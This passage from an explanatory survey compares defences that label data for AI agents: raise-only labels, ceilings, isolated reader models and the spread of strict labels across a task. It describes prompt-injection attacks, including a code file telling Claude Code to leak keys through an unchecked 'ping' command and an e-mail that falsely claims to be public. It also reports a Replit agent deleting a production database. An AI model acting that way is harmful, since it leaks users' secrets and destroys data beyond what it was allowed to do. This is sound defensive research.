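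Labelling documents in advance adds exposure even if the agent already sends its documents to the same provider, because the labeller reads every document in the store, including those the agent will never open. If the store has 100,000 documents and the agent opens 2,000 of them in a year, labelling them all sends the provider 50 times as many documents as the agent does that year.

The best answer to the exposure problem is to run the labeller on the organisation's own machines. This need not reduce accuracy for passwords and keys, since the fine-tuned Llama model did better than GPT-4o in Rahman and colleagues' test. There is less evidence for reader lists, because Thornton and colleagues' clinic experiment used only commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for running models locally costs $6,950, and Dragos adds that most teams should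 run their own models only for the most sensitive work. But a team needs labels to know which work is most sensitive, so it has to do at least the first round of labelling locally.

Running the labeller locally doesn't make it more accurate or harder to fool. It also creates a program that reads every secret in the organisation, and if that program logs documents or quotes them when it explains its labels, the logs need protection too. The exposure is completely removed only if the labeller doesn't need the documents, as when Ji and colleagues had a model label tools from their descriptions.

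### Are people and fixed rules any better?

People and fixed rules make mistakes too, so a trusted computing base without a model would still be imperfect. In Anthropic's test, people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Claude Code asked them to approve. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people clicked through more than 90% of browser security warnings without reading them. They also describe how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database in July 2025. They blame settings that gave the agent too much access during a development task.

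Rules written by experts can also fail. Claude Code's developers required human approval for many commands that can send data to unknown destinations but mistakenly exempted "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used this gap. A code file contained a hidden instruction for the agent to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. When the computer looked up that address, it sent the keys to a server that the attacker controlled.

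Even a gate that runs only fixed rules depends on judgement, because somebody has to turn a policy such as "do not share sensitive data" into code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that any automatic check of whether the code matches the written policy is probabilistic, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

These examples answer the regress well, because they show that fallible judgement was part of the trusted computing base long before language models. They don't address the risk that the labeller and the agent will fail together. A tired employee may approve a dangerous command, but an instruction in invisible text won't be the reason. The mistake with "ping" was serious, but developers can correct such a rule once, and no wording in a later document will change it back. Among labellers with similar error rates, the one whose errors overlap least with the agent's gives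 the most protection.

Wang and colleagues treat current practice as further evidence for relying on people. As of April 2026, they found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Companies have since given models a larger role, and Claude Code now uses a model to screen commands by default. But it also uses permission rules and an optional sandbox, so it doesn't rely on the model alone either.

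The remaining defence of model-written labels is that, realistically, the data would often have no labels without them. In a store of a million old files, labels that are sometimes wrong may be better than none.

Whether a model's labels are better than none depends on how the gate treats unlabelled data. Microsoft's experimental release treats it as trusted and public. A model that can only tighten those labels can't let out data that the gate would otherwise have blocked, however badly it performs. It can still block ordinary work, expose documents to whoever runs it, or make people careless because they assume that every secret has a label. If the gate blocks unlabelled data, the model is useful only when it loosens a restriction. Each time it does so wrongly, it can let out data that would otherwise have stayed blocked, so the circularity objection applies in full.

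## Designs that limit the harm from a wrong label

A labelling model will sometimes make mistakes, and an attacker can deliberately cause them. The damage depends largely on what the rest of the system allows based on the model's label. Several designs restrict this, and an organisation can combine most of them.

### Letting the model only tighten a label

In raise-only labelling, ordinary code sets a starting label from the data's origin, and the model may make that label stricter but never looser. The code joins the two labels in the same way as when an agent combines two pieces of data:

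final label = origin label ⊔ model's label

The result is at least as restrictive as the origin label, whatever the model answers.

Suppose a customer, Dana, e-mails a company's support address. The message contains Dana's API key and a statement that the message is public. Ten support staff share the mailbox, but only Alex, who handles account access, needs the key. The code uses the mail server's records to mark the message "untrusted" and to put Dana and the ten staff on the message's reader list.

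If the model detects the key, it cuts the list to Dana and Alex. If the claim misleads it into proposing "everybody", the intersection with the starting list is still Dana and the ten staff. If it also proposes "trusted", the join keeps the message untrusted. Fooling the model therefore only lets the agent send the key to nine more employees, all of whom could already open the mailbox. The agent still can't send the key to outsiders or make a payment in response to the e-mail.

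This protection depends on an accurate origin label. If Dana had pasted the key into a public bug report, its origin label would have been "public", and a fooled model would have left it unchanged. Raise-only labelling also can't correct an origin label that is too strict, such as the "untrusted" mark on files that a public project's own developers wrote. A saboteur can still trick the model into tightening labels until the gate blocks ordinary work, so somebody needs the authority to loosen them.

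*Progent* (2025) applies the same principle to an agent's permissions. When a component proposes a change to them, a solver checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. If the new policy allows nothing more, the change takes effect automatically. Restricting chat messages to one recipient would therefore be automatic, while adding a tool that sends e-mail would need approval. An attacker who fools the component can take permissions away but can't add any without approval.

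### Relabelling up to a ceiling

Raise-only labelling needs a starting label, and some tools return data without one. In APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, a cast, which can be a language model, supplies the missing label when a check needs it. Ordinary code accepts the cast's label only if it is at least as strict as the ceiling the operator declared in advance. Otherwise the check fails.

Suppose Dana's e-mail arrives through a tool that supplies no labels, and the company has set the ceiling for that mailbox at "untrusted, readable by Dana and the support staff". The table compares the reader lists the two designs produce.

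| The model's answer | Raise-only labelling | Relabelling up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the key and allows only Dana and Alex | Dana and Alex | Dana and Alex |
| Misses the key and allows all support staff | Dana and all support staff | Dana and all support staff |
| Believes the claim and allows everybody | Dana and all support staff | No label, so the check fails |

Under a ceiling, Dana's claim that the message is public backfires because the code rejects the resulting label. An attacker would do better to make the message look like routine support mail, which would get the loosest label the ceiling allows.

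The ceiling therefore determines the worst case. If the company gave every mailbox the ceiling "all employees", a key that the model missed could reach the whole company. A separate ceiling for each source is safer, but somebody has to set them all. In practice, a person assigns one label to a whole source as its ceiling, and the model may make finer distinctions within it.

### Whether the rules or the model come first

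Many systems use both fixed rules and a model. If the model reviews only what the rules flag, the system labels an item sensitive only when both agree, which favours precision. If the model also reads everything the rules passed over, and either one can label an item sensitive, the system favours recall. Running the model first gives the same result, as long as the rules can add a sensitive label but not remove one.

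Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are sensitive. The rules find 60% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, while the model finds 90% and wrongly flags 4%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 60% | 45 | 57% |
| Model alone | 90% | 36 | 71% |
| Model reviews the rules' hits | 54% | about 2 | 97% |
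| Either can flag a document | 96% | about 79 | 55% |

Letting the model dismiss a rule's hits suits a tool that sends alerts to busy people, but it is risky for a gate because an attacker can write text that causes the model to dismiss a real secret. In Dana's e-mail, a rule would probably recognise the key's format, but a model that labelled the message public might overrule it. If either the rule or the model can flag a document on its own, the rule's hit stands. A company could use both arrangements, with the gate using the stricter label and the model's label determining which alerts people see first.

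Rules can also decide the clear cases, whether the answer is yes or no, and leave the rest to a model. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent's actions rather than on labels. An operator writes a policy listing trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. Code checks every file change and network request against the policy, then releases, refuses or holds it. A model or a person decides only the held actions.

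The system can often postpone that decision while the agent works on a private copy of the files. In one example, an agent follows instructions on a web page and installs a small script that runs whenever the agent saves its code changes. The policy can't determine whether the script is legitimate, so the system keeps it in the private copy. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the model then has good evidence for discarding the script.

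On AgentDojo, this system cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Without the model, the system refused everything the policy couldn't approve. Attacks then succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. A fooled model could still release a held action, but it couldn't overturn a refusal.

### A model drafts and a person approves

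Thornton and colleagues recommend that accountable people write access policies, since the models in their clinic experiment were far less reliable on reader lists than on confidentiality tiers. A model could save those people time by drafting each list, which a person with authority over the records would then approve or correct before the gate uses it. The clinic experiment did not test this arrangement, so its results don't show how many wrong drafts a reviewer would catch.

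Approving 10,000 documents separately, at one a minute, would take 167 hours. But the clinic's 105 documents use only nine different reader lists, so a reviewer could approve one list for each of the 21 document types. At ten minutes per type, that would take three and a half hours, however many documents there are.

Approving lists of readers by record type can miss exceptions. The clinic allows only doctors to read ten especially sensitive records, but a general list for clinical notes could expose them to nurses. A model could look for such exceptions under the raise-only rule, which would let it remove readers from the approved list but never add any. Only widening access would then need a person's approval.

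Reviewers may also approve drafts too readily, as people did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. It may help to show reviewers who would gain access beyond the usual list, because those additions could cause a leak. An organisation can also plant wrong drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. Review is most practical when there are few labels and they rarely change, as with the 80 tool labels that people corrected for SEAgent.

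### A separate model that reads but cannot act

An agent often needs a fact from a text that it shouldn't trust. In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, the main model can get it from a second, isolated model that has no tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Ordinary code stores the text of the e-mails in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name.
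2. The main model asks the isolated model whether the e-mails contain a meeting request. The system permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The main model reads the answer. If it is "yes", the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

A stranger's e-mail could still trick the isolated model into reporting a meeting that nobody requested or inventing the details of one. But the main model never reads the e-mail, so the e-mail can't trick it into sending a file or making a payment.

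Under the strict rules, even the "yes" is untrusted, because it comes from a stranger's text. FIDES therefore adds the type of answer to the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer, which carries a single bit, and refuse free text from the same e-mail. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the FIDES results show the effect of hiding text but not of limiting answers.

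Kravchenko and colleagues use a similar method in APPA and point out that checking an answer's form doesn't show that the answer is true. Short answers can also leak secrets. An attacker who controls the questions can learn a 128-bit key from 128 yes-or-no answers. APPA's operators therefore have to decide separately whether to trust an answer and who may read it.

Microsoft has built this pattern into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Once a developer turns on a few settings, the framework hides untrusted results in variables, sends questions about them to an isolated model, and requires the user's approval for any action that breaks the policy. The main model can also read a hidden result directly, which makes its session untrusted.

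This protection depends on the integrity label, which FIDES and Microsoft's framework use to decide what to hide. If a labeller marks a stranger's e-mail as trusted, the text goes straight to the main model. A persuasive e-mail cannot cause that mistake if the system sets the integrity label from the data's origin and never lets a model loosen it.

An isolated model can also help decide whether to release information. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate checker model receives only the protected records and the text that the agent is about to send, and approves the text only if it is unrelated to the records. The checker can recognise a paraphrased diagnosis that a regex would miss, and it never sees the web page or message that may have misled the agent. However, it does read text written by the agent, so a hijacked agent could include a sentence addressed to the checker.

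### What strict labels cost

All these designs tend towards strict labels, and the combination rule spreads those labels to everything an agent writes afterwards. Researchers call this label creep. The gate then starts to block harmless actions, and the user must either approve them one by one or abandon the task.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in teams of agents without using language models. The simulation generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some of the calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up under a secret label.

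The layout of the agents made a modest difference. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls labeled secret was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central coordinator than when agents contacted each other directly, because the coordinator picks up the label of everything it passes on. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Adding more agents helped too, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout stopped labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a controlled way to loosen them.

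*SPA* and Costa and colleagues both tested real models on AgentDojo, without attacks, to measure how many tasks fail as a result. In SPA, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The paper also tests this design on a version of AgentDojo in which later requests reuse earlier results.

| Agent and tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% |
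| Ordinary agent, travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| FIDES, office tasks | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| FIDES, travel tasks | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| SPA, all tasks | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The ordinary agent lost nothing on travel tasks because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted session as long as no confidential data leaked. The checks cause far greater losses when a task requires the agent to act on outside information. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. SPA's losses have the same main cause. Better labels wouldn't prevent these losses, because the file does come from an untrusted source, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk.

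### Working around a strict label

Reading more data never loosens an agent's label, so when the gate blocks an action, APPA gives the agent a list of permitted ways to proceed. These include getting approval for that one action, using a version of the data from which an approved tool has removed the sensitive parts, and doing the risky reading in a temporary branch.

A branch starts as a copy of the agent's conversation and label. If the branch opens a stranger's bug report, only the branch becomes untrusted. It can then return a few values to the main session in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. If the operator has approved values of that kind, the main session keeps its original label, and the agent can still update an internal database.

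The researchers tested APPA on 20 company tasks with three models. It completed 87% to 91% of them, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion dropped to 35.0% when the agent no longer received the list of ways forward and to 56.5% when it couldn't use branches. On a benchmark from other developers, APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks and again stopped every attack. The company tasks favour APPA because its researchers designed them to exercise its features. The results also depend on the operator having described every tool correctly.

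An agent can also plan around the labels. In Prudentia, designed by Kolluri and colleagues, the main model receives its current label and each tool's policy. Before opening an untrusted text, it must justify doing so. The researchers ran agents on OpenAI's o3-mini model and counted the approvals each kind of agent needed in the AgentDojo tasks it completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
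|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The approval counts assume that a person would have approved every request in a completed task, so they measure how often the agent interrupts people, not how well people decide.

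Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a text, or mark it as trusted. If a colleague's e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval of one job, because a hostile eleventh job in the same e-mail would go through with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets. They prefer to ask the user about each action, because whether someone should release private data depends on the situation. APPA is stricter still, since each approval covers one exact action and never loosens the session's label.

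### Dropping labels that the answer didn't need

Labels would also spread less if an answer didn't have to carry the label of every input. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Suppose an agent looks up New York's population and finds the figure on both a trusted and an untrusted page. The system estimates how much less likely the model would be to give the same answer without the untrusted page. If the difference is small, the system removes the page, has the model answer again and labels the new answer "trusted".

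The second run makes this safe. If the system wrongly judges a document unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document. An attacker can still add distracting text that keeps the label strict, and the method may need many extra model runs when there are many possible labels.

As a baseline, the researchers asked the model which documents had influenced its answer, which amounts to having it predict the label of its own output. In a test with 14 documents per question, the two sizes of Llama 2 identified exactly the right set of documents for only 1.59% and 12.70% of questions, while the proposed method reached 85.94% with both. On a simpler test with two labels, asking the model allowed a looser label in 45% and 80% of the cases where one was possible, compared with 85% and 95% for the proposed method. Llama 2 is now very old, and a current model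 would probably do better. But without the second run, an answer that may contain a secret would still get a loose label if the model was wrong about which documents had influenced it.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead of this approach. A second model, or a small network that examines attention patterns, selects the parts of the conversation needed for the next step. The system hides the rest before the agent takes that step, so the labels on the hidden parts no longer apply. On AgentDojo, this stopped every attack that broke the policy and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%.

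*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, keeps the original answer and estimates which inputs the answer used. It reads the model's attention in a single pass, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. The researchers used labelled examples to set its threshold so that it would miss about 1% of the inputs an answer used. On unseen program code, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity check.

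Xu and colleagues also prove that weak attention to an input doesn't rule out its influence, so the tool can offer only a statistical guarantee. The guarantee holds on average, and only when new data resembles the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker's text may not resemble them. A missed label is also more harmful with this tool than with the 2024 method, because the answer came from a model that had read the secret. For a financial report or a patient's record, the extra run without the secret file is probably worthwhile.
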